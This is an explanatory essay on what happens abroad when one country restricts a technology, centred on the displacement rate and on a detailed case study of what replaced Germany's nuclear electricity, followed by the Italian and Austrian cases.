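# When one country restricts a civilian technology: what moves abroad

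## What it means for a restricted technology to move abroad

A unilateral restriction is a ban, moratorium, funding limit, licensing block or cancellation that one country, or the European Union acting as a bloc, adopts for a technology while other countries carry on with it. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023. Italy gave up its own after a referendum in 1987, and Austrians voted in 1978 not to start the one plant their country had built. In 2011 France banned fracking, the injection of high-pressure fluid to crack rock and release oil or gas. Several other governments have also banned it. EU farmers grow almost no GM crops (plants altered by genetic engineering), though the EU imports them in bulk as animal feed. In West Germany in the 1980s, permit disputes delayed factories for making drugs with genetically engineered bacteria. From 2001 the US government funded research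 on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) only if it used cell lines that already existed. These cells come from an early embryo and can develop into any tissue. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union went on building theirs. More recently, governments have blocked particular AI services and halted new data centres, and some people want one country to slow its work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

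Opponents of nearly all these measures have objected that if we stop, others will do it instead. This objection combines the claim that foreigners will do more *because* we stopped with the claim that they were going to do it anyway. Both can be true of the same technology, but they require different evidence and have different consequences for policy.

### What can follow a cut at home

When a restriction lowers a country's output of something, some buyers may go without. Others may switch to a replacement made in the same country, which is called domestic substitution. For example, coal plants may generate the electricity that closed reactors no longer supply. Producers abroad may also make more of the restricted product to fill the gap. This increase, caused by the restriction at home, is called displacement.

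A restriction can lead to all three at once, and low displacement does not make it a success. If coal fully replaces nuclear power at home, nothing has moved abroad, but people living near the coal plants breathe more soot. Whether something has moved abroad also depends on which activity is counted. When a country closes reactors and imports electricity from gas plants across the border, electricity generation has moved abroad but nuclear power has not.

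Continuation abroad is foreign activity that would have happened even without the restriction. It can defeat the restriction's purpose as fully as displacement can, because foreign laboratories still create the danger the restriction was meant to prevent. But the restriction did not cause this activity, and repealing the restriction would not stop it. With displacement, a restriction can undo its own effect, whereas continuation limits how much any one country could have achieved by restricting the technology.

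Climate economists make the same distinction. They use "carbon leakage" to mean a rise in emissions abroad caused by climate policy at home. *Does China's Pilot Carbon Market Cause Carbon Leakage?* distinguishes a strong sense, which covers only emissions that shift because of the policy, from a weak sense, which also includes shifts due to production technology or a country's natural endowments. The two are easy to confuse in practice. CEESE, a research centre in Brussels, warns on its reference page *Carbon leakage* that the ratio usually used to measure the strong sense can include foreign emissions that rose for other reasons.

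### The displacement rate

That ratio is still the most useful single number, provided it counts only the changes that the restriction causes. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines the leakage rate as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions* (Kiuila, Wójtowicz and colleagues, 2014) replaces the plain increase with emissions abroad under the extra policy minus emissions abroad without it. The two scenarios may differ only in that policy, so any milder rules the country already had belong in both.

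The same idea works for reactors, soybeans or laboratories. The displacement rate, D, is:

D = (activity abroad with the restriction − activity abroad without it) ÷ (activity at home without the restriction − activity at home with it)

The net reduction worldwide is then the home cut times (1 − D). If a restriction cuts home output by 100 units and causes foreign output to rise by 30, D is 0.3 and the world total falls by 70. At the same D, a country that wants the world total to fall by 100 must cut about 143 units at home. The home cut needed for each unit of worldwide reduction grows as D rises, and at D = 1 no home cut lowers the world total. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives an example of D = 1, in which a Dutch carbon price on power stations lowers Dutch emissions by one tonne, but the Netherlands imports more electricity and emissions in other European countries rise by one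 tonne.

A unit produced abroad often does more or less harm than one produced at home, but the calculation so far treats them as equal. Let r be the harm a foreign unit does relative to a home unit. The reduction in harm is then the home cut times (1 − rD). If a foreign unit does twice the harm, the 30 new units abroad do as much harm as 60 at home, and total harm falls by the equivalent of only 40 home units. The restriction stops helping once D reaches 1/r, which is 0.5 in this case. If a foreign unit did half the harm, the restriction would help until D reached 2.

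| D | World output, after a home cut of 100 | Total harm, if each foreign unit does twice the harm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | falls by 120 | falls by 140 |
| 0 | falls by 100 | falls by 100 |
| 0.3 | falls by 70 | falls by 40 |
| 0.5 | falls by 50 | no change |
| 1 | no change | rises by 100 |
| 1.2 | rises by 20 | rises by 140 |

Bitcoin mining shows how much r can matter. Miners' computers compete for a reward of new coins, and the size of the reward doesn't depend on how many machines are competing. When one country's miners switch off, everyone else's share rises, so mining elsewhere expands until the total is roughly back where it was. In *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) therefore assumed full relocation, with other countries taking up the lost computing power in proportion to what each already had. Under that assumption,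 a ban in Canada, where much of the electricity is hydroelectric or nuclear, would raise the network's emissions by about 5.6%, while a ban in Kazakhstan, where the grid is far dirtier, would cut them by about 7.6%. These figures are simulations by researchers at blockchain institutes, not measurements, and they depend heavily on where the miners go. Ibañez and colleagues also report an earlier estimate by Sang and colleagues for a Chinese ban, in which global emissions fell by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing activity and rose by 4.4% if they went wherever mining was most profitable.

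Carbon leakage rates measure harm rather than output, so they already include r. For example, if a country's steel output falls by 100 tonnes and foreign output rises by 60, the leakage rate is 1.2 when foreign mills emit twice as much carbon per tonne as domestic ones.

D can also exceed 1 in plain output under special conditions. If foreign factories' unit costs fall as they grow, the orders they take from the restricted country may let them cut prices and sell more than the home producers did. One model that the IPCC cites reached leakage of up to 130% by assuming falling unit costs of this kind, strategic behaviour by firms and interchangeable goods. Rates in manufacturing data are mostly far lower. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* reports a median of about 3% and an average of 14%.

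D can also fall below zero if a restriction at home reduces the activity abroad, most likely because other countries copy it. If home output falls by 100, foreign producers add 30, and a neighbouring country adopts the same rule and cuts 50, then activity abroad falls by 20, D is −0.2, and the world total falls by 120. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, in *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies*, found that when one country adopts a carbon price, the probability that a neighbour adopts one rises by several percentage points on average. In their simulations of emissions, the cuts from imitation could be larger than the cuts at home for many countries, which would put D below −1.

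Many published estimates leave out the possibility that other countries will copy a restriction. Kiuila and colleagues, for example, hold other countries' policies fixed, and would put D at 0.3 in the example with the neighbour. That is a sensible way to isolate the market response, but a reader who takes the figure for the whole effect of a restriction will be too pessimistic where copying is common. The reader will be too optimistic if a rival country responds by subsidising the technology, which a fixed-policy estimate also leaves out.

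### Local and worldwide harm

Whether a high D makes a restriction ineffective depends on where the harm falls. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a cut in emissions has the same effect on a country's climate whether it happens at home or abroad (briefing for the European Parliament, 2020). If D = 1 for a harm of this sort, the country bears the burden of the restriction and gets no benefit.

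Some harms are local, such as a drilling site's pollution of nearby wells or an aircraft's sonic boom over farmland. A country that keeps out the drill or the aircraft removes the harm from its own territory, even if all of the activity moves abroad. Foreigners may now bear the harm instead, which is a serious moral objection if they are poorer or less able to refuse, but the restriction has achieved what its supporters wanted.

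Many harms lie in between. Fallout from a reactor accident can cross a border, so it matters a good deal whether a foreign reactor is 50 or 5,000 kilometres away. People who support the same restriction may also be concerned about different harms. If a country stops funding embryo research and laboratories abroad take up the work, this satisfies someone who objects to paying taxes for it, but not someone who objects to the destruction of embryos anywhere.

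### How activity gets abroad

The quickest route is usually importing the product. Consumers keep using it but buy it from a foreign supplier, which may take days where cables, pipelines or ports already exist. Net imports (imports minus exports) are the useful measure because they also include the effect of a fall in exports. If a country's net exports drop from 50 units to 20, its net imports have risen by 30, even though it still exports more than it imports.

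Firms can also relocate, either by building their next factory or laboratory in another country or by moving staff and equipment there. How long this takes depends on what has to move. Cryptocurrency-mining computers travel in shipping containers, and Ibañez and colleagues allow two months for the whole move. A chemical plant takes longer because it needs a site, permits and trained people. Once it is running abroad, the company has little reason to bring it back if the restriction ends. Announcements of such moves are poor evidence by themselves that the restriction caused them, since companies also go abroad for lower taxes or to be near growing markets, and may blame a regulation for a decision they had already made.

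Research may depend more on money than on premises. When a government withdraws funding, a foreign government may recruit the scientists, or a charity, company or regional government at home may pay for the same work. Only the foreign funding counts as displacement. Replacement funding at home makes the cut in research smaller than the cut in the government's budget, and the denominator of D must be the cut in research.

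Foreign rivals sometimes take the market without anyone moving abroad. The home firm shrinks or never enters, and a competitor already established elsewhere gets its customers. This is easy to miss because no factory closes and no scientist leaves. It is also easy to exaggerate, because sales the rival would have made without the restriction count as continuation.

Restrictions also affect other countries indirectly, through prices. When a large country burns less fuel, the world price falls and users elsewhere burn more. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) compared this effect with the loss of sales to foreign competitors in simulations of EU climate policy. Leakage through fuel markets was larger except when fuel suppliers responded strongly to price and fuel users hardly responded at all. A ban on *producing* a fuel raises the price instead, so foreign producers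 pump more and some users cut back. The more easily foreign supply expands, the closer D comes to 1.

Any of these market shifts is easier when the goods are very similar and competitors abroad are strong. Transport costs, local market conditions and buyers' attachment to particular varieties limit the shifts. For such reasons, a review that the IPCC cites concluded that substantial carbon leakage was unlikely in practice.

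### Finding out what a restriction caused

D compares the actual world with a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what the world would be like without the restriction. Nobody can observe that second world, and most disputes about displacement are about the counterfactual.

A before-and-after comparison can overstate displacement because some of the change would have happened without the ban. Suppose a country's output of some product falls from 500 to 380 units in the years after a ban, while output abroad rises by 80. Dividing 80 by 120 gives 0.67, which suggests that two thirds of the lost output moved abroad. But suppose demand was already shrinking, and an otherwise similar industry in a country without a ban lost 20 units over the same years. Then the ban caused a fall of 100, not 120. If 50 of the 80 new units abroad came from plants already under construction before anyone proposed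 the ban, only 30 are displacement. D is therefore 0.3, less than half the before-and-after figure.

This way of correcting the home figure is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group that a policy affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that it did not affect. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular account of that year's economics award, describes a famous example. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Counting jobs only in New Jersey before and after would have mixed the effect of the wage with other changes in the economy, so the economists David Card and Alan Krueger also counted jobs in neighboring eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum had not changed. By this comparison, the increase had no effect on the number of people working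 in New Jersey's fast-food restaurants.

The method relies on what economists call the parallel-trends assumption. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) describes this as requiring the change in the comparison group to capture every influence on the outcome over time except the policy itself. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy. The check is useful, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) explains why it cannot prove that the assumption holds. Trends that matched for years may still diverge after the policy for an unrelated reason, such as a fuel shortage that hits one country harder.

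Displacement makes the effect of a ban harder to measure, because the country that looks like the best comparison is often where the activity moves. If a neighbour's industry would have lost 20 units but picked up 10 from the restricted country's customers, it shows a loss of only 10, and the method attributes a home cut of 110 to the ban instead of 100. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that this bias always runs opposite to the spillover, so gains abroad make the cut at home look too large. He thinks it may explain a disagreement about Empowerment Zones, poor American neighbourhoods where businesses get federal incentives to set up. Researchers who compared the zones with mostly distant areas found significant falls in poverty. Others used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no statistically significant effect, as one would expect if the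 benefits had spilled over the boundary.

His remedy is to separate out the places close enough to be affected by the policy and compare only with unaffected ones. This works for a neighbourhood or a river valley, but much less well for oil or soybeans. These trade at world prices, so a large country's ban may affect every producer.

When there is no clean comparison group, economists often simulate the world economy with and without the policy. The results then depend partly on the simulation's assumptions. When Kiuila and colleagues varied how easily producers and consumers could substitute one good for another, even the sign of the leakage rate could change.

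For a one-off decision, such as the cancellation of an airliner, there may be no comparison group or usable model, so the counterfactual has to come from contracts, order books, budgets and dates. Dates are especially useful. If a foreign programme was under way before the restriction, the restriction did not cause it to start, though the programme may have grown larger or survived longer once a competitor was gone.

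## What replaced Germany's nuclear electricity

German utilities opened their first nuclear power stations in the 1960s and their last in 1989. By 2010 reactors supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Protesters had gathered at building sites since the 1970s, and opposition spread after fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached Germany in 1986. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998. It banned new reactors and, around 2000, negotiated a phase-out that would close the last one by about 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right government later renegotiated the deal so that the newest reactors could run into the 2030s.

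Merkel dropped this extension after the Fukushima accident in Japan on 11 March 2011. Within days her government took eight older reactors off the grid, and by the end of May it had decided to keep them shut and to close the other nine by 2022. Nuclear plants still supplied up to 13% of German electricity in 2021, according to *Cross-border impacts of nuclear phase-out policies on the European power system*, a 2026 paper by Vargas Aranda, Ramirez and colleagues. When Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run a few months past the deadline, until 15 April 2023.

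### How a power market fills a gap

Power stations have to generate electricity at the moment people use it, so when a reactor closes, other plants must make up its output immediately. In a wholesale market, the cheapest plants to run sell first, and the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that running costs per megawatt-hour in Germany in 2010 were about $10 for nuclear, $54 for lignite (soft brown coal), $65 for hard coal, $78 for gas and $198 for oil. Wind and solar plants cost almost nothing to run, but they already generate as much as the weather allows and cannot increase their output when a reactor closes.

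The cheapest plant with spare capacity therefore fills the gap. On a night when demand is low, that may be a lignite plant running at half power. On a winter evening, the coal plants are already at full power, so a gas turbine has to be started.

Power plants in neighbouring countries compete with German plants on the same terms until the cross-border cables reach capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, the average wholesale price was about €62 per megawatt-hour in France, €93 in Germany and €113 in Austria, according to *Records for solar and wind offshore*, a bulletin from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). At such prices, traders buy electricity in France to sell in Germany, and buy it in Germany to sell in Austria. If a German reactor closes, the German price rises a little, so Germany imports more from France and exports less to Austria. Both changes raise Germany's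 net imports, and an Austrian gas plant may have to run to replace the lost German supply.

### The estimate for 2011 to 2017

Jarvis and his co-authors first compared the twelve months on either side of 15 March 2011, matching hours with similar demand after subtracting wind and solar output. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatts. Hard coal plants produced 2 to 3 gigawatts more, and gas plants produced about 2 more on average, rising to 6 when demand was very high. Lignite plants added about 1 gigawatt when demand was low. This pattern is consistent with the plants' running costs.

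Such a comparison becomes less reliable over longer periods. Between 2011 and 2015 coal got much cheaper and gas got more expensive, so coal plants would have replaced some gas generation even if every reactor had stayed open. To cover the years to 2017, Jarvis and colleagues had to estimate how each power station would have run without the closures.

The researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly observations of individual large plants from 2015 to 2017. The model predicted how much electricity each plant would generate given demand, weather, fuel and carbon prices, and the other plants available. It treated each border connection as another power station, with negative output whenever Germany exported. The researchers then ran the model twice over 2010–2017, first with the reactors that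 were actually open and then as if the closed ones had kept running at 80% of capacity, a cautious assumption because newer reactors often reach 90–95%. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effect.

On data held back from its training, the model explained 61% of the hourly variation in how hard plants ran and 93% of the variation in annual averages. The method gives no standard errors, so the results have no conventional margin of uncertainty. The table shows the results as annual averages from March 2011 to the end of 2017, in terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours).

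| Source | With the closures | Without them | Change | Share of lost nuclear output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 | |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 | 54% |
| Lignite | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 | 11% |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.3 | 16% |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 | 1% |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 | 19% |

Domestic substitution was therefore much larger than displacement. German coal plants replaced about two thirds of the lost output, and foreign power stations of all kinds replaced about a fifth. For nuclear power itself, the displacement rate D would have reached 0.19 only if foreign reactors had generated all the extra foreign electricity. That is unlikely because reactors are cheap to run, so their owners already use them most of the time. French operators turn theirs down when demand is low, so D was probably a little above zero. Nobody could have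 built a new reactor in response quickly enough to matter in these years.

The differences in the table are more reliable than the levels. The model's average for gas is below the recorded output in both 2010 (53.6 TWh) and 2017 (72.3 TWh), while its average for lignite is above both recorded figures (130.9 and 137.9 TWh). Some of this may come from differences in what the datasets cover. But a model that overstates coal output and understates gas output may also overstate how much of the gap coal filled. The simpler comparison around March 2011 gives some support for this, since gas replaced roughly two fifths of the lost output in the first year. If the model does overstate coal's share, the closures did less damage through coal smoke than the table implies, though German fossil-fuel plants still replaced most of the nuclear output.

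The last row of the table reflects that Germany exported less electricity than it would have without the closures, even though its net exports rose from 3.5 TWh in 2010 to 33.5 TWh in 2017. Over that period, wind, solar and hydroelectric output grew by 96.5 TWh, while nuclear output fell by 64.2 TWh. Had the reactors stayed open alongside the new wind and solar plants, net exports after March 2011 would have averaged 27.4 TWh a year instead of 17.2. Foreign plants generated the other 10.2 TWh. German coal output was about as high in 2017 as in 2010, but it would have fallen without the closures.

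### What the closures cost

Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of the closures at $12.2 billion a year. They attribute about 1,100 extra deaths a year to air pollution from burning more coal, gas and oil, and these deaths account for $8.7 billion of the total. They also count higher running costs ($1.6 billion), damage from an extra 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide ($1.8 billion) and illness ($0.2 billion). They estimate that lower accident risk and less nuclear waste save $0.2 billion.

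*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), the journal version by the same three economists, gives a range of €3–8 billion instead. The change of currency explains little of the difference, as $12.2 billion was about €10.8 billion at 2017 exchange rates. The journal version also uses data up to 2019, according to *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022), a summary for general readers. But the number of deaths and the value placed on them probably matter most, because deaths account for over 70% of the 2019 total.

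The 2019 draft tested both. It valued each death at $7.9 million. At about $3 million, the OECD's figure for Germany, the total falls to $6.4 billion. The authors also estimated deaths using pollution monitors near the power stations, and found 493 a year. They preferred the higher count because the monitors covered fewer pollutants and this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. Using the lower count and the lower value together would bring the total to roughly $5 billion, or a little under €5 billion, which is well into the published range.

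Even the lowest estimated cost, €3 billion a year, is hard to justify by accident risk alone. The draft assumes that the reactors would have run ten years longer without the phase-out, so the extra costs last 21 years and total about $250 billion. The highest estimate for the cost of the Fukushima accident is about $750 billion, so the closures would pay for themselves only if Germany otherwise faced about a one-in-three chance of such an accident over that period. At €3 billion a year, the required chance is closer to one in ten. A statistical study that Jarvis and colleagues cite gives a 50% chance of an accident that large somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of the world's reactors, so its own risk over the 21 years was about 1% at most.

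A sufficiently cautious government might still have closed the reactors, and a 2015 survey found that 81% of Germans supported doing so. The phase-out removed a small risk of a disaster on German soil but caused deaths among people living near German power stations, so both harms are largely local.

### Whether renewables replaced the reactors

Defenders of the phase-out often say that wind and solar power replaced the reactors, and the raw figures support this. Between 2010 and 2022, nuclear output fell from 140 to 34 TWh while wind and solar output rose from 50 to 186 TWh, according to Sauvons le Climat (2023), a French campaign group. Coal and lignite output also fell, from 263 to 170 TWh.

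Germany closed reactors and burned less coal at the same time, which some critics of the phase-out overlook. But the fall in coal use doesn't show what effect the closures had. If Germany would have built the same wind and solar plants anyway, keeping the reactors open would have cut coal use further. The lost 106 TWh of nuclear output equalled more than 60% of Germany's coal-fired electricity in 2022, though some of it would have replaced gas or gone to neighbouring countries.

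So the dispute is about whether the phase-out made Germany build more renewables. Some evidence suggests it did. Before Fukushima, the government aimed to get at least 30% of electricity from renewables by 2020, and afterwards it raised the target to 35%. In a separate test, Jarvis and colleagues attributed this entire increase to the phase-out, which meant 30 TWh of extra renewable output a year by 2017. Under that assumption, German fossil-fuel plants produced about 5 TWh a year less than in the main estimate, and the cost of the closures fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Higher market prices probably had little further effect, since wind and solar owners received a guaranteed price. Deschenes reports that the main finding also held with data to 2019.

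A defender of the phase-out could argue that some of Germany's wind farms exist because of it. The coalition that negotiated the phase-out around 2000 also introduced the law guaranteeing prices for renewable electricity, and it may have needed the support of anti-nuclear voters to pass that law. This argument would be hard to test, and a counterfactual that starts in 2011 leaves it out by taking the earlier law as given.

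*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint by Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, extended the analysis to all 17 reactors. They calculated from hourly generation data that without the phase-out Germany could have avoided 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, 5,800 deaths and nearly 55,900 severe illnesses. Fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6% of Germany's electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9%.

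The totals for emissions and deaths are lower than the 2019 draft implies. The draft's 36.3 million tonnes a year adds up to about 247 million tonnes by the end of 2017 alone, with more than 7,000 deaths. The claim about fossil fuels goes further. A gap of 20 percentage points is most of what nuclear plants supplied before 2011, so Pineda and colleagues seem to assume that nearly all the nuclear output would have replaced fossil fuels inside Germany. Jarvis estimates that a fifth of it would have gone into trade. The lower fossil share is better read as the most the reactors could have achieved.

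### Emissions under the EU cap

None of these estimates shows how much extra carbon dioxide reached the atmosphere. Jarvis and colleagues left out emissions in neighbouring countries. Their German figures imply about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour from gas and 0.9 from hard coal. At those rates, the extra 10.2 TWh of net imports would have added about 4 million tonnes abroad if gas plants generated it all, or about 9 million if hard coal plants did.

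The EU also caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Each plant must surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the EU decides how many allowances to issue. It had fixed the rules for the 2013–2020 cap before Fukushima. When German coal plants burned more, they used allowances that, say, a Polish power station or a Spanish cement works could have used. Under a strict cap, emissions elsewhere would eventually fall by as much as German emissions rose, so the phase-out would not change Europe's total emissions. This is the reverse of the Dutch carbon-price example in the previous section.

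In practice, the cap was loose because firms held well over a billion surplus allowances after the 2008 recession. German plants could therefore burn more coal without forcing other firms to cut emissions at the time. If the surplus allowances had all stayed valid, firms would have used them later, and the cap would still have offset the German increase. But in 2019 the EU began moving part of the surplus into a reserve, and in 2023 it began cancelling allowances in the reserve above a certain limit. It could not cancel allowances that German coal plants had already used, so the cap did not fully offset their extra emissions.

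In a simplified example, 100 spare allowances go unused. While the surplus is large, the reserve takes in 24% of it each year, so 24 of them enter in the first year and about 75 have entered after five. If the EU later cancels those 75, the 75 tonnes they permit will never be emitted. But if a German coal plant had used the 100 allowances just before the reserve opened, the reserve could not have taken any of them in. The extra coal would then have raised Europe's total emissions by 75 tonnes, with the cap offsetting only 25. The offset grows once the surplus has shrunk and allowances are scarce, so the climate effect of the same closure can depend on its date.

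The draft's $1.8 billion figure for climate damage is probably too high, because it counts every extra German tonne as an addition to the world total, even though the EU's emissions cap could have led to cuts elsewhere. The cap matters less for the estimate of deaths. People near German coal plants breathed the smoke whether or not a factory in Spain emitted less, although that factory's neighbours may have breathed slightly cleaner air.

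### Electricity trade after the last closures

Germany was a net exporter of electricity until 2023 and has been a net importer since, according to the industry association BDEW, cited in dpa-AFX's *Deutschland exportiert mehr Strom* (2026). The last three reactors had produced 34 TWh in 2022, so their closure must have contributed to the change, but coal output fell too. Coal plants supplied 36.2% of German electricity in the third quarter of 2022, when gas was scarce, 23.4% a year later and 20.6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *Stromerzeugung im 3. Quartal 2025* (2025). BDEW's *Stromerzeugung und -verbrauch in Deutschland* (2025) shows output from coal and lignite falling from 91 TWh in the first nine months of 2023 to 73 TWh in the same months of 2024.

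The reactor closures do not explain the whole change in trade. French nuclear output collapsed in 2022 because of repairs and then recovered, which would have made imports more attractive even if Germany had closed nothing. If net imports still replaced the same share of lost nuclear output as in 2011–2017, losing 34 TWh would have raised them by about 6.5 TWh a year. Actual net imports were 17.9 TWh in the first nine months of 2025 alone. Either foreign plants now replace a much larger share of the lost output, or most of those imports had other causes. Determining which would require a new estimate of what trade would have been after 2023 without the closures.

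Germany was a net exporter of electricity in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since the end of 2023, according to Atlasinfo's *L’Allemagne redevient un exportateur net d’électricité au T1-2026* (2026), which cites Network Agency data. The German wholesale price averaged €102.17 per megawatt-hour, slightly below the €105.43 in neighbouring countries, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Net export of electricity in the first quarter* (2026) attributes mainly to high renewable output and lower gas prices. Germany returned to net imports in the second quarter, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026). Destatis' *Stromerzeugung im 3. Quartal 2026* (2026) shows that it exported 1.2 TWh more than it imported in the third quarter. This return to net exports coincided with record third-quarter wind and solar output, but also with 15.8% more coal generation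 than a year earlier.

Germany's electricity trade was nearly balanced over the first nine months of 2026, and whether the country was still a net importer depends on the method of counting. Destatis' *Elektrischer Strom im Wert von 4,3 Milliarden Euro* (2026) gives imports of 49.2 TWh and exports of 48.8 TWh, based on commercial trades. *Deutschland wieder Stromexporteur* (2026), an article on an investors' website, cites a BDEW figure of about 2 TWh in net exports for the same months.

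Germany's import surplus almost vanished while the reactors stayed shut. The investors' article treats the new figures as a refutation of the idea that closing the reactors left Germany permanently dependent on imports. The figures do count against permanent dependence, but they are not evidence that the closures had stopped affecting trade. As in 2017, Germany might have exported far more with the reactors running.

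A balance in terawatt-hours also does not show when Germany trades. It tends to sell when wind and sun are plentiful and prices are low, and to buy when electricity is scarce. In those nine months, imports cost €116 per megawatt-hour on average, while exports earned €87. Germany therefore paid €1.4 billion more for imports than it received for exports, although the quantities were almost equal. Reactors would have generated electricity during many of the expensive hours.

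The nuclear share of the imported electricity is harder to establish because Destatis does not record which fuels foreign plants use. Denmark, which has no reactors, was the largest supplier, followed by the Netherlands, which has one. France came third with 7.6 TWh, or 15% of the total. About two thirds of French electricity is nuclear, so French reactors accounted for roughly a tenth of German imports. Several smaller suppliers, including Switzerland, Sweden and Czechia, also have reactors. Even if half of the electricity from outside the top three suppliers were nuclear, the nuclear share of German imports would be only about a third. These figures are less certain still because some Swedish electricity reaches Germany through Denmark.

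This share would not measure the effect of the German closures, because France would have run most of its reactors anyway and sold the electricity at home or to other buyers. If France sends more electricity to Germany and less to Italy, an Italian gas plant may make up the difference. The extra electricity then comes from gas, even though German import statistics record a delivery from France.

### Reactor builders, imitators and proposals to return

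Siemens built all 17 of the reactors Germany was operating in 2011. In 2001, it had merged its nuclear business into a company controlled by France's Framatome, keeping a 34% stake. The companies had announced the merger in 1999, before the phase-out agreement, and no German utility had opened a reactor since 1989. Siemens had run out of domestic customers for new reactors well before the government banned new plants, so the ban explains little of the company's initial withdrawal from the nuclear business.

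The 2011 decision had a clearer effect. In 2009 Siemens had announced that it would leave the French venture and work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. In September 2011 Siemens's chief executive dropped the Rosatom plan and said the company would stop building nuclear plants, citing the position of German society and politicians. Rosatom kept building reactors, as it had before and would have done with or without Siemens. Framatome kept many of the former Siemens engineers in Erlangen, Bavaria, so German expertise came under French control, but not all of it left the country.

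Other governments also turned against nuclear power, but the dates give little reason to think they copied Germany. Belgium had passed its phase-out law in 2003, and the Swiss government announced its plan in May 2011, a few days before Merkel's coalition settled on closing all German reactors by 2022. Fukushima is a more likely common cause.

Some German politicians want to bring nuclear power back. Before the 2025 election, the Christian Democrats proposed examining whether the most recently closed reactors could restart, but they left the idea out of the coalition agreement they signed with the Social Democrats that spring. The plants' owners had repeatedly said they did not want to run them again, and workers had already begun dismantling them.

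## How Italy and Austria gave up nuclear power and bought electricity abroad

Austria and Italy gave up far less nuclear power than Germany. Austria never switched on its only commercial reactor, and Italy's reactors met about 4% of national electricity demand in 1986. Both countries have since bought a lot of electricity from neighbours that run reactors. When the Italian Senate voted in September 2026 to bring nuclear power back, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni complained that Italy imports nuclear electricity from nearby countries but cannot produce it, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Nucleare sostenibile, via libera del Senato alla delega al governo*. She described the trade fairly, but the closure of Italy's reactors doesn't necessarily explain the imports, and most of the dates suggest other causes.

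### Austria's unopened reactor

In 1972 the German company KWU began building a reactor of about 700 megawatts at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. The Austrian government wanted to depend less on imported energy and planned three more plants, according to Country Studies. Both main parties supported the project until 1978, when the conservative ÖVP said safety questions were still open. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, did not want his party to take sole responsibility, so he called a referendum. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected the finished plant.

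In *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer attributes the referendum result more to party politics than to the protest movement. Polls had predicted a clear majority for opening the plant. The ÖVP told its supporters to follow their consciences, and many in its strongholds stayed at home. Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December, but public opinion swung back towards opening Zwentendorf. In March 1985 the Social Democrats proposed a second referendum and won the vote in parliament by 91 to 90, far short of the two-thirds majority they needed. The plant's shareholders agreed to liquidate the company that same month. The project had cost 14 billion schillings, or €1.02 billion, according to *After the referendum*, a history on a website about the plant. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 ended the debate, and in 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution.

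### Rain, gas and Austrian imports

At 80% of capacity, Zwentendorf would have produced about 4.9 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of Austria's electricity at the time. For about twenty years, Austria replaced this output mostly with domestic generation. The utilities built a coal and gas power station at nearby Dürnrohr and kept adding dams along the Danube. In both 1990 and 2000, the country still exported slightly more electricity than it imported.

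Austria became a regular net importer of electricity only in the 2000s, as its consumption grew. By 2015 net imports had reached about 10 TWh, or a seventh of consumption. Austria and Germany shared a wholesale price zone at the time, and German coal and wind power often undercut Austrian gas plants, so their owners left them idle.

Austria exported 4,747 GWh more electricity than it imported in 2024, its first net export in 14 years, according to its grid operator APG (2026). In 2025 it imported 5,360 GWh more than it exported, about 9% of what consumers drew from the public grid. The balance shifted by 10,107 GWh between the two years, and hydropower output fell by almost the same amount, from 40,367 to 30,374 GWh.

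APG counts scheduled trades and leaves out parts of Vorarlberg and Tyrol. Oesterreichs Energie's *Stromstatistik 2026* (2026), from the electricity industry's association, covers physical flows for the whole country. Its figures differ, but the pattern is the same:

| TWh | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 49.4 | 37.1 |
| Gas | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Wind and solar | 16.9 | 18.4 |
| Consumption, excluding pumped storage | 69.9 | 71.5 |
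| Net imports | −6.8 | +4.1 |
| Net imports as a share of consumption | −10% | +6% |

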